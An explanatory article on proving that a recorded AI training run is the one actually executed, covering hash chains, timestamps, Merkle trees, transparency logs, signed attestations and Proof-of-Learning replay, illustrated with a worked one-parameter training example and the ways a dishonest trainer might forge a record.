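# Proving That a Recorded AI Training Run Is the One That Was Executed

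## What it means for a training record to match the run

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. A training run is the whole computation that finds these numbers. It begins with starting values, usually random ones, and adjusts them thousands or millions of times until the outputs fit the training data. Developers save a good deal of information during the run, mostly for their own use, and could give this record to an outsider as an account of how the model was made.

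A training record can be false, and nobody can check it by simply reading the model's history off its finished parameters. The trainer (called the "Prover" in much of the literature) runs the training, writes the record, and makes claims about the training. It may have a reason to distort the record. The verifier checks the trainer's claims. Research on how to check them is at an early stage. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes much interest in proving which version of a model is running, and lists evidence about training among the directions for future research.

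### One step of training

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, a program runs the model on a batch of examples from the training data and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Finally, it adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, following a rule called the optimizer. Many optimizers keep some numbers from one step to the next, such as a running average of past gradients. These numbers are called the optimizer state.

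Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write the step as a function, which in simplified notation is

(θ, s, d) → (θ′, s′)

Here θ stands for the parameters, s for the optimizer state and d for the batch, and the primes mark the values after the step. Training also uses random numbers, for instance to set the starting parameters or shuffle the data. A computer generates these from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Liu and Sharma include the seeds in s or d, so the same three inputs give the same two outputs. Anyone who has the inputs can therefore recompute a step and compare the outputs, which is the idea behind replay. Real hardware adds some noise, which complicates the comparison.

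A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one point in the run, usually with the optimizer state. A transcript is the full record: the code, the settings and seeds, the data in the order it was used, and a series of checkpoints. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, gives a definition close to this one. Because one checkpoint of a large model may fill terabytes, trainers save them only occasionally, and a verifier would have to recompute the training steps in between.

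For current models, the transcript has to cover two different stages. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, separates pretraining, which produces a raw model of text, from the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches the model to write code or solve science problems. The trainer can list the pretraining data in advance, but Shavit points out that some forms of reinforcement learning generate data during the run, so those data can be listed only afterwards.

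### A run small enough to do by hand

In this example, a model has one parameter, w, and outputs wx for an input x. The loss on an example (x, y) is (wx − y)²/2, so the gradient is (wx − y)x. The optimizer multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, 0.1, and subtracts the result from w. Training starts at w₀ = 0 and uses four batches of one example each.

| Step | w before | Batch (x, y) | Output wx | Gradient | w after |
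| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 2) | 0 | −2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | (2, 4) | 0.4 | −7.2 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.92 | (1, 3) | 0.92 | −2.08 | 1.128 |
| 4 | 1.128 | (2, 2) | 2.256 | 0.512 | 1.0768 |

The finished model is the number 1.0768. Its transcript contains the update rule, the learning rate, the four examples in order, and the checkpoints 0, 0.2, 0.92, 1.128 and 1.0768.

This small run shows why a transcript needs all those parts. Training on the same four examples in reverse order gives a final w of 1.2764, so a list of the data without their order does not determine the result. The result can also depend on the optimizer state. The rule above does not use earlier moves, but a common variant, momentum, adds a fraction of the previous move to each new one. With that fraction at 0.9, step 2 would end with w at 1.1 instead of 0.92, starting from the same w and batch. A verifier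 given w = 0.2 and the batch (2, 4) would also need the settings and the optimizer state to tell which result was right.

### Four claims in one

A trainer who hands over a training record and calls it true makes four claims. Integrity is the claim that the record has not changed since someone made it. Origin is the claim that a given party, machine and program made it at a given time. Faithfulness is the claim that the recorded steps are the ones the machine computed. Coverage is the claim that the record leaves out no relevant training. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

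Suppose the trainer has the number 1.0768 but does not want to reveal how it got there. It makes up the checkpoints 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0768, lists the four examples beside them, signs the file and stores it where nobody can alter it. The file has integrity and the right origin, since it is unchanged and came from the trainer, but the steps it records never took place. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes inventing checkpoints as the simplest way to fake a transcript, with the trainer hoping that the verifier lacks the computing power to recompute enough of them. In the toy run, one line of arithmetic exposes the fraud, because step 1 leads from 0 to 0.2, not to 0.3. The same check on a large model takes far more computation.

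A more careful forger would leave the true checkpoints alone and change the data. The forger could replace the third example, (1, 3), with (2, 2.88). The output is then 1.84, the gradient is again −2.08, and w again moves from 0.92 to 1.128. The arithmetic in every line of this transcript is correct, but the transcript is false because the machine used (1, 3). Coverage is still complete, since four steps took place and the log has four.

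Faithfulness is a claim about what happened, and correct arithmetic is only evidence for it. Choi and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to require that a verifier can detect checkpoints the declared training could not have produced. They also require uniqueness, which means the trainer must not be able to find a different dataset that would honestly lead to the same final parameters. A record must meet both requirements before we can treat its steps as the steps of the run. Even then, the match is approximate in practice. Choi and colleagues concede that any check that uses much less compute than the original training will almost certainly miss a transcript that differs in only a few data points, and they aim to catch substantial differences. Shavit likewise defines a transcript as fake only if it is at least a minimum distance from the true one.

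Integrity and origin can also fail on their own. Suppose the trainer mistyped the second result as 0.29 and someone later corrected it to 0.92 without leaving a trace. The log now describes the run accurately, but it lacks integrity because it was altered. Origin fails if a rival copies the true file and presents it as a record of its own work. The copy is unaltered and every step in it took place, but the rival's claim of origin is false.

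Coverage is awkward because the fault is in what the record omits. Suppose the trainer submits a log that starts at w = 0.92 and contains only steps 3 and 4. Both steps are genuine, but half the work is missing. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, describes a realistic case in which a developer trains first on privately scraped data and then on the trust's data, but declares only the second part. Shavit describes a trainer that reports one long run as many short ones, each starting from the previous one's final parameters but presenting them as a fresh initialization. Choi and colleagues describe the extreme case, a transcript that declares the final parameters to be the starting point and so contains no steps that could be false.

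These logs are arguably unfaithful too, because they record 0.92 as a fresh start when it was not. A rule about permissible starting points would expose some of them, but it would not reveal a second model trained without any log visible to outsiders. Shavit likewise acknowledges that if companies volunteered transcripts of their large runs, this would not prove that they had trained nothing else.

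### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Three tools from cryptography appear in nearly every scheme for checking training. One is the hash, a short digest computed from a file of any size. Changing 0.92 to 0.93 in the toy log produces a completely different digest. Two different files with the same digest must exist, since there are more files than digests, but finding such a pair is infeasible. Liu and Sharma assume this of a cheater with limited computing power. A verifier who recorded the digest in March can therefore tell in June whether the file has changed.

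A trainer can digitally sign a file using a pair of keys, one kept secret and one published. It uses the secret key to compute a signature from the file. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the secret key. A valid signature is evidence that the file came from the trainer, but it shows only that someone with the secret key signed the file, which could have been a thief or a careless employee.

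A commitment is a published value that fixes some data without revealing them. The owner can open it later to show the data, but can no longer change them. Suppose the verifier asks about step 2 of the invented log before the trainer has committed to anything. The log goes from 0.3 to 0.7, which is wrong, so the trainer computes the right answer, 0.98, and presents that instead. The arithmetic checks out, and the verifier never learns that the log had a different number. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for auditing training by sampling, prevents this by making the trainer commit to its saved states before anyone picks the intervals to check.

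A commitment made after training stops the trainer from changing the record later, but the record may already be false. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method in which the trainer commits to the data and the starting state before the first step, and the proof of each later step includes hashes of the states before and after it. Shavit argues that a trainer who has yet to run the training cannot tailor false data to fit the result, because the result is still unknown. The forger who swapped in (2, 2.88), for example, had to know that w would go from 0.92 to 1.128. This argument assumes that the training has not yet taken place, since a forger who had already rehearsed the entire run in secret would know both numbers. To establish the timing, Shavit suggests that the chip log a hash of the commitment, which would prove that the commitment came before the chip's snapshot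 of the parameters.

None of these tools inspects the computation. A program hashes invented numbers as readily as real ones.

### Who wants the proof, and of what

Scientists who compare results most need the record to be faithful, especially about the data. Liu and Sharma built their system because readers of machine-learning papers usually have to trust the trainer or repeat an expensive run. One form of cheating they consider is training a model on the questions later used to test it. If (1, 3) is a test question, a trainer could hide its use by swapping it for (2, 2.88) in the record.

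A regulator with a compute threshold mainly needs the record to cover the whole run, and needs agreement on what counts. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that this class includes systems whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The toy log that starts at 0.92 would report half the true total, even though every line is in order. What counts can also be unclear in published figures. For example, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, discusses Anthropic's statement that its frontier models for the most part used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and relays a clarification that this includes the reinforcement learning stage. A commenter replied that the statement concerned most of the models released that year, so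 some could have been larger. Outsiders have to rely on the company's own statement for the number. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor key metrics, including how it allocates its computing power.

States that are party to an agreement need coverage even more, since they may suspect each other of hiding whole data centers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody effectively monitors would get around almost any limit on the inputs to AI research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, accordingly ask companies to log every workload in a database that accounts for all the computing time they use. States also cannot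 take faithfulness for granted. Shavit assumes an opponent willing to spend more on a forgery than the original training cost, which someone committing ordinary scientific fraud would be unlikely to do. A state will also not want to show its rival the data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes sending the transcript to a data center that both sides trust. The trainer would have to show there that it is the only feasible transcript for the parameters that inspectors observed on the chips.

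A training log usually comes before a court because two parties are already in a dispute, perhaps over who made a model or whose data went into it. Choi and colleagues trace their own problem to such disputes, where a party uses a transcript to support a claim of ownership or copyright. The rules of evidence begin with authentication, which means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. For a log file, the first questions are therefore who made it, when, and whether anyone has altered it since.

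## Hash chains, signatures and timestamps: showing that a record was not changed

Integrity is the cheapest of the claims to check. One published hash is enough for a finished log, but a large training run can last for months, and the log grows all the while. A hash chain suits a growing log better, because the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, recordᵢ is the log's entry for step i, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.

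### The chain on the toy run

In the four-step run with one parameter, record 0 holds the code, the settings and the starting value w = 0, and h₀ is its hash. Each later record holds a batch and the new value of w. Suppose someone changes the batch of step 2 from (2, 4) to (1, 7.4) after the run. The gradient is still −7.2 and w still moves from 0.2 to 0.92, so recomputing the step would not expose the swap. The chain does expose it:

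| Entry | Original record | Record after the change | Digest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | settings, w = 0 | same | h₀ stays the same |
| 1 | (1, 2), w = 0.2 | same | h₁ stays the same |
| 2 | (2, 4), w = 0.92 | (1, 7.4), w = 0.92 | h₂ changes |
| 3 | (1, 3), w = 1.128 | same | h₃ changes |
| 4 | (2, 2), w = 1.0768 | same | h₄ changes |

Records 3 and 4 are the same as before, but their digests change because each digest depends on the one before it. A verifier who kept only h₄ can therefore detect a change anywhere in the log. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, h₄ is 32 bytes. If the verifier also has the earlier digests, the first one that no longer matches belongs to the altered record.

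Cutting off the end of the log is harder to notice. A log that stops after step 3 is a well-formed chain ending in h₃, so the verifier has to know the last digest or the number of entries.

### Why the chain needs an anchor outside the trainer's control

In the toy run, a trainer who holds the whole log can alter step 2 and recompute h₂, h₃ and h₄. The new chain is as internally consistent as the old one. A laptop could recompute even a chain of a million short entries in seconds. The chain protects the record only if somebody else holds a digest that the trainer cannot retract.

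The trainer's own signature does not provide this by itself, since the trainer can sign the new version with the same key. The signature becomes useful once the verifier has a copy of the signed h₄. The trainer then cannot easily deny signing it, and a second signed log with a different h₄ would be evidence of tampering. In many disputes, though, the verifier gets involved only after the run, so someone else must have kept the digest.

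A timestamping authority can provide evidence that a log existed by a certain time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) defines a protocol for this. The trainer sends the authority a hash of the log, and the authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and sends it back. The authority never sees the log itself. The timestamp is not evidence of who made the log, because the protocol forbids the authority to name the requester in it. To establish that as well, the trainer can sign the log first and then request a timestamp for the log and signature together.

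The authority could still sign a false date, perhaps for a paying customer. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) sought a method that would work even if the authority was dishonest. Their model was the inventor's laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. In their linking scheme, each certificate contains the hash of the client's document, the time, and information from the previous certificate. After the next request arrives, the service tells the client who made that request. Someone who doubts a timestamp can ask the next client for her certificate and check whether it contains the disputed hash. They can then continue the check with later or earlier clients.

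This makes it hard for the service to misdate a document. Postdating would require information from requests the service has not yet received, and backdating would require inserting the document's hash into certificates that other clients already hold. Haber and Stornetta found one fraud that remains possible, which is to fabricate a chain of certificates longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check.

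Publishing the hashes makes that fraud much harder. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) suggested printing a daily hash in newspaper advertisements, which libraries in many places would preserve on microfilm. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, according to the blog post *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020), which includes 2018 photographs of Haber with the current hash in the *New York Times*. Anyone inserting a backdated training log into that chain would have to alter newspapers already in libraries.

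Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme with no central service. A pseudorandom generator turns the document's hash into a list of k users, who each sign the hash and the time as witnesses. A cheat cannot choose the witnesses, because the hash determines the list. If a fraction ε of all users would help with a fraud, the cheat has to try about ε⁻ᵏ hashes before the list consists only of accomplices. With half of the users corrupt and 60 witnesses, that is about 10¹⁸ attempts. If 90% were corrupt, about 400 witnesses would give similar protection.

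A dispute over a model may begin years after the training, when the original hash function or signature method may no longer be safe. Bayer and colleagues showed how to renew a timestamp before the old method becomes unsafe, by using a newer method to timestamp the document together with its old certificate. Timestamping the certificate alone, as Haber and Stornetta had first suggested, fails if someone learns to find two documents with the same hash under the old function, because the old certificate would then fit both.

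### Logs on a machine that an intruder may take over

An anchor protects only the entries that existed when the trainer sent off the digest. Until the next anchor, an intruder or a dishonest employee could still rewrite entries added since. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a log designed for this situation.

The logging machine starts with a secret key, A₀, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it extends the hash chain and computes a checksum of the new chain value that nobody can produce without the current key. It then replaces the key with its hash, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in after entry 3 finds only the key for entry 4. Since nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards, the intruder cannot recover the earlier keys or forge the earlier checksums. The intruder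 can delete entries, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion because it has a record that the log was started and checks that it ends with a valid closing entry.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that nothing can protect entries written after an intruder takes control. This is a serious limit for training records, because the party under suspicion is often the trainer, who controls the machine from the first entry. The trainer could copy A₀ before the machine erases it and later compute every key and checksum for a false log, so the method needs hardware that hides its keys even from its owner.

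Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines record each other's current chain values in their logs. Anyone rewriting one log would then have to rewrite the others as well. This adds little if one trainer owns all the machines, but it would help if some of them belonged to a cloud provider or a regulator.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inefficient when the verifier needs to check only one entry. To show that step 3 used the batch (1, 3), the trainer must supply the digest before that step and every record after it. A Merkle tree allows a much shorter proof.

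For the toy run, the trainer hashes the four batches to get a, b, c and d, then hashes these in pairs to get g = H(a ‖ b) and h = H(c ‖ d), and then computes the root, H(g ‖ h). To prove that the third batch is in the tree, the trainer reveals (1, 3) and the two hashes d and g. The verifier hashes the batch to get c, combines c with d to get h, combines g with h, and compares the result with the published root. The other three batches stay private, apart from their hashes. In practice the trainer would add a random number to each batch before hashing it, because an outsider could otherwise find such simple batches by hashing guesses.

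Each doubling of the number of batches adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. In a run with n batches, the proof for one batch needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for one batch among a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Bayer and colleagues introduced trees to timestamping so that a single hash published in a newspaper could cover any number of documents, while each owner kept only a short list of hashes.

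A membership proof shows that a batch is in the committed set, but not that the machine trained on it. An ordinary Merkle tree also offers no comparably short proof that a batch is absent, so an author who wants to check that a book was not in the training data would need to see the whole list, or at least the hashes of all its items.

### Logs that can only grow

The best-known public logs that use Merkle trees record website certificates. Browsers rely on these certificates, which are signed statements that a certain key belongs to a certain site, but the companies that issue them sometimes issue a wrong one. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify public logs that site owners can search for certificates they never requested. They note that the mechanism could log any kind of data. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's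 technical standards, published the specification as experimental.

The log regularly signs a tree head, which contains the current root and the number of entries. A consistency proof shows that a newer tree still contains all the entries of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose a trainer publishes a tree head after step 2 of the toy run, when the root is g, and another after step 4. The proof is the single hash h. The verifier computes H(g ‖ h) and compares it with the new root. If they match, the first two batches are unchanged. For a tree with n entries, the proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 21 for a million entries.

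A trainer could publish a tree head every day of the run. An outsider would need to keep only the latest tree head to check that the next one extends it.

Laurie and colleagues also close a loophole in simple Merkle trees. Before hashing, they put one marker byte in front of a log entry and a different one in front of a pair of hashes. Without these markers, the hash of the string g ‖ h would be the root of the toy tree, so a cheat could present that string as a single log entry.

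### Different logs for different people

A trainer that runs the log itself can show a regulator a tree whose third batch is (1, 3) and a copyright owner a different tree whose third batch is (2, 2.88). Both can receive valid membership and consistency proofs, because each tree is correct on its own. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

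The regulator and the copyright owner could detect the trick by comparing tree heads. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots are evidence of misconduct that the trainer itself signed. Engineers call this exchange of tree heads gossip. Laurie and colleagues describe it as an active area of research and do not specify how to do it.

Log operators have since turned to witnesses, independent parties that check each new tree head against the last one they saw and then countersign it. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, a user can require countersignatures from a set number of witnesses before trusting a membership proof. Witnesses do not judge the log's entries. transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains that a witness to a log of device software cannot tell whether the software is legitimate. Witnesses to a training log could not tell whether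 a recorded batch was the one used, either.

If two users trust entirely separate groups of witnesses, the log's operator could show each group a different tree without anyone noticing, according to a message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a public logging project. The regulator and the copyright owner are safe from this only if at least one honest witness has countersigned both of their tree heads.

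### Why the moment of commitment matters

Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) note in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that a commitment can show that a message does not depend on information revealed later. A training log needs this protection for the data, the starting parameters and the code, so the trainer should commit to all three before the first step.

Besides swapping data or passing off earlier training as a fresh start, a forger can exploit settings that are still open. Take the invented log that runs 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0768. If the trainer may choose the learning rates afterwards, then rates of 0.15, 0.059 and 0.13 make its first three steps arithmetically correct, up to rounding. (No rate rescues the fourth step, where the gradient is zero.)

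A timestamp on the commitment does not fully establish the order of events. Haber and Stornetta warn that time may pass between making a document and stamping it, so a stamp is generally evidence only that nobody has back-dated the document. A stamp of 1 March on a dataset shows that the dataset existed by then, but the trainer could have finished the entire run in February.

Bayer and colleagues give the principle that closes this gap. A record that includes an event nobody could have predicted must have been made after that event. A trainer could first commit to the data and code, then wait for a public source to publish a random number, and derive from it the seed for the starting parameters and the data order. A rehearsal in February would have used a different seed and probably produced different checkpoints. This works best for a run that starts from random values, because in a run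 that starts from an existing model, the random number can change only things like the order of the data.

Timestamps made during the run further limit how a record could have been forged. Haber and Stornetta observe that if stamping is part of creating a document, the stamp sets both an earliest and a latest date for it. Their example is a telephone switch that cannot process the next call without linking information from the last one. A trainer could likewise stamp each checkpoint as it is produced and add the latest public hash to the log before the next step. A forger would then have to produce the false checkpoints at the pace of the claimed run, without knowing how the later ones would turn out, but the stamps would not prove that any training was taking place.

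At the end of the run, the trainer must commit to the log before anyone picks the steps to check, as the OVIG protocol requires. The trainer can do this by publishing a Merkle root over all the checkpoints. The verifier then draws step numbers at random, and the trainer reveals the checkpoints for those steps with their membership proofs.

The random numbers also have to come from a source that the trainer cannot influence. If they are derived from the root, no verifier has to be present, but the trainer can retry until the selection is favorable. Suppose half of the steps are false and 20 are selected for checking. All 20 will be genuine about once in a million attempts. For each attempt, the trainer only has to change an irrelevant comment in the log and recompute the root, and a laptop can do this a million times in minutes. The expected number of attempts is ε⁻ᵏ, as with corrupt witnesses,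 where ε is now the fraction of steps that are genuine and k is the number checked. The verifier has to check many more steps or supply the random numbers itself.

### Signed claims about models

Software developers already sign statements about how they built a program, and several proposals extend the practice to models. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, use in-toto, a format for such statements, and Sigstore, a service for signing them. Their training claims cover the following matters:

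- the datasets and how the trainer sampled from them
- the training scripts and configuration
- the software environment
- the optimizer settings and seeds
- the type of hardware
- the start and end times, with checksums of the logs and digests of the output files

Each signed claim includes the digest of the model file, so nobody can attach the claim to a different file. Before an organization lets a model into its systems, a gate in its software pipeline checks the claims and accepts, quarantines or blocks the model. The proposal is a position paper, and the evaluation it outlines has not been done yet.

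Rekor is Sigstore's public log of signatures. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that the log prevents someone from producing a signature and then hiding it. Such logs do not run forever. In *Rekor v2 GA*, Sigstore announced that it would eventually shut down the 2025 instance of Rekor v2 after deploying one for 2026. A trainer who expects a dispute years later would benefit from storing the log's proofs with the training record.

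These tools are useful against an outsider who swaps a model file or tampers with a software package. They protect much less against a trainer who lies, because the trainer can put a valid signature and the correct model digest on a false statement about the data.

Two proposals submitted to the IETF have a similar problem. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, meaning that one person wrote and posted them. Neither has official standing as a standard, and each expires after six months unless its author renews or replaces it.

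*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft with a stated expiry date of 2 October 2026, proposes that the trainer sign a Merkle root of all training documents, then sign a statement about the finished weights that includes a hash of the statement about the data. Membership proofs would let the trainer show a court one document without revealing the others. But the trainer fills in the field that links the data to the weights, so someone who had trained on other data could produce the same chain of signatures. Sharif warns that an attacker who steals the provider's top-level key can forge the whole chain; a dishonest provider could do the same, because it already has that key.

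*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) covers the decisions of AI systems after deployment and explicitly excludes the origin of training data. The draft is still relevant because it separates integrity from completeness. An operator could delete unfavorable entries without changing the others. Kamimura proposes consistency proofs and sequence numbers to expose such deletions, and suggests publishing Merkle roots on outside systems so that an operator cannot rebuild the entire log. These measures can reveal that someone removed an entry after it entered the log, but they cannot reveal an event that the operator never logged, at least if the operator also assigns the sequence numbers.

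### The Proof of Training Ledger

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies a hash chain directly to training. The paper is mainly about pricing training data, and its Proof of Training Ledger is meant to give buyers and sellers a record they can audit.

At the start, the trainer computes a Merkle root from the identifiers of the training documents and commits to the starting parameters. The commitment is a hash of the parameters together with a random number, which prevents others from finding the parameters by hashing guesses. After each step, or at chosen checkpoints, the trainer adds an entry with the step number, the identifiers of the documents in the batch, the model's scores on a validation set and a commitment to the new parameters. Finally, it links the entries in a hash chain that begins with the commitment to the starting parameters. An auditor makes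 four checks:

1. The document identifiers produce the committed Merkle root.
2. The entries, hashed in order, produce the final hash of the chain.
3. The first commitment matches the expected starting parameters, and the last one matches the claimed model.
4. The recorded scores and data valuations are consistent with the entries.

The design has gaps even as a test of integrity. The Merkle root covers only document identifiers, so a trainer could replace a document's text without changing its identifier or any digest. Using a hash of each document as its identifier would fix this. The trainer can also rebuild the chain until an outsider holds the final hash, and Xu and colleagues leave publication on a blockchain to future work. The entries also omit the code and the optimizer state, which a verifier would need to repeat a step. The experiments test the pricing method, using 12 training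 examples in each of three subject areas, and do not include attacks on the ledger.

Even if all of this were fixed, a larger problem would remain, because a log of training steps that never took place can pass all four checks. Suppose the trainer submits the invented log, with checkpoints 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0768, alongside the identifiers of the four real examples. The identifiers produce the right root, and the chain is in order because the trainer built it from these entries. The first commitment matches the true starting value, 0, and the last matches the true model, 1.0768. The trainer can even run the invented intermediate models on the validation set and record their real scores. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the checks establish the integrity and traceability of the record, but not that the training computation was executed correctly.

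## Repeating sampled steps: testing whether the recorded computation took place

A log of training steps that never took place can pass every hash check, so the verifier also checks its arithmetic by replaying steps. Replay means computing a recorded step again and comparing the result with the record. To check step 3 of the toy run, the verifier takes the recorded checkpoint, w = 0.92, and the batch (1, 3). The gradient is −2.08, so the new w must be 1.128, which matches the log.

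The verifier did not have to repeat steps 1 and 2 for this, because the checkpoint contains everything they contributed. On a large run, the verifier can likewise repeat a small sample of the steps, using a small fraction of the compute that training took.

### Proof-of-Learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned replay into a protocol for a trainer to show that it carried out the computation that led to a model. The protocol was meant for cases where someone steals a model and both the thief and the owner claim to have trained it. It was also meant for cases where a company spreads its training over computers it does not control and wants to know whether they did the work.

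The trainer keeps a record with four parts:

- W, the checkpoints, saved every m steps
- I, the list of examples used in each step
- H, hashes of those examples
- A, other information such as the optimizer and the learning rate

The trainer encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes or timestamps it. To check a stretch of the run, the verifier starts from a recorded checkpoint Wₜ, repeats the next m steps and gets its own version of the next checkpoint, W′ₜ₊ₘ. The stretch passes if

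d(W′ₜ₊ₘ, Wₜ₊ₘ) ≤ δ

Here d is a distance between two lists of parameters, such as the square root of the sum of their squared differences, and δ is the tolerance. In the toy run, which has one parameter, d is the difference between two values of w.

Jia and colleagues required that checking a record take no more computation than training, and that forging one take at least as much as training. They did not try to stop forgers willing to use more computation than training takes. A thief who has to do as much computation as training the model would require gains little by stealing it.

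The verifier also has to check where the run started. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were the random starting weights. Jia and colleagues test statistically whether the first checkpoint looks like a sample from the claimed random distribution. In their experiments, the test failed after an average of seven training steps on one image classifier and one step on another. If the run started from an existing model, the trainer must supply a record for that model too.

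To save computing time, the verifier repeats only the stretches with the largest changes in the parameters. Honest changes tend to be small, and Jia and colleagues expected a forger's errors to be easiest to detect in large ones. However, the trainer can predict which stretches a fixed rule like this will select. A later protocol, described in *SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025), chooses them at random instead. This also makes it possible to calculate the chance of catching a false record.

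### The chance of catching a false step

Suppose that the verifier checks each step with probability p, and that k steps are false. The verifier misses any one false step with probability 1 − p, and misses all of them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the verifier checks 1% of the steps, the formula gives these results:

| False steps in the run | Chance of catching at least one |
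| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99% |

The length of the run does not appear in the formula. In a run of a million steps, 300 false steps are 0.03% of the total, and repeating about 10,000 steps gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But if only one step is false, the verifier would have to repeat 95% of the run to have the same chance of finding it.

The formula holds only if the trainer commits to the whole record before the draw and cannot predict or influence the draw. The verifier must also draw each step independently. If the verifier instead repeats whole stretches between checkpoints, k has to count false stretches rather than false steps. For example, if all 300 false steps lie in one stretch and the verifier checks 1% of the stretches, the chance of detection is 1% rather than 95%.

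Finally, the formula assumes that a false step always fails when the verifier repeats it. The forged step in the toy log, which replaced (1, 3) with (2, 2.88), would pass even if the verifier repeated the entire run. The assumption can also fail on real hardware, because honest steps do not repeat exactly and the verifier has to accept results that are merely close.

### Why honest replays differ

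Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00. Adding a second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding this to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

Training involves enormous numbers of such sums. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation, split each long sum among many parallel threads. The order in which they combine the partial results can depend on which thread finishes first, and may also differ between GPU models.

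The discrepancy after one step is tiny, but the next step then starts from slightly different parameters, so the gap grows. Jia and colleagues measured this by repeating the training of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, from the same starting parameters with the same data in the same order. They compared the error with the distance between two models trained independently. The largest error from repeating a single step was about 0.1% of that distance, but after repeating the whole run of 78,000 steps, the final parameters differed by about 95% of it. A verifier therefore learns little from repeating the whole run and comparing the end results, and has to restart from recorded checkpoints often enough to keep the error small. For ResNet-20, one checkpoint per pass through the data, or every 390 steps, was enough to keep the error well below the distance between independently trained models.

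Another solution is to make the hardware add in a fixed order. Jia and colleagues tried the deterministic settings of PyTorch, a widely used training library. These reduced the final difference for ResNet-20 to about 57% of the yardstick, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not reduce the difference for the larger ResNet-50.

More recent results are much better. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, chose a deterministic version of each operation separately and achieved training that repeats exactly, down to the last bit. They measured the cost on Llama 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using eight of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs:

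| Length of training texts (tokens) | Normal time per step | Deterministic time per step | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the extra time went into computing gradients for attention, the part of the model that relates the tokens (words or parts of words) in a text to one another.

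These figures are for a setup where communication between GPUs is easy to make deterministic. Large training runs often also use tensor parallelism, where several GPUs share each large matrix multiplication and add up their partial results at every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the fast method for this addition was not deterministic for messages above 128 megabytes. The two deterministic alternatives lost 64% and 89% of the communication bandwidth. They estimate that the smaller loss could add 6 to 10% to the time per step, though the effect may be slight if the GPUs can compute while they communicate. They have not measured this in a full training run. To avoid the loss, they propose writing a special program for the addition.

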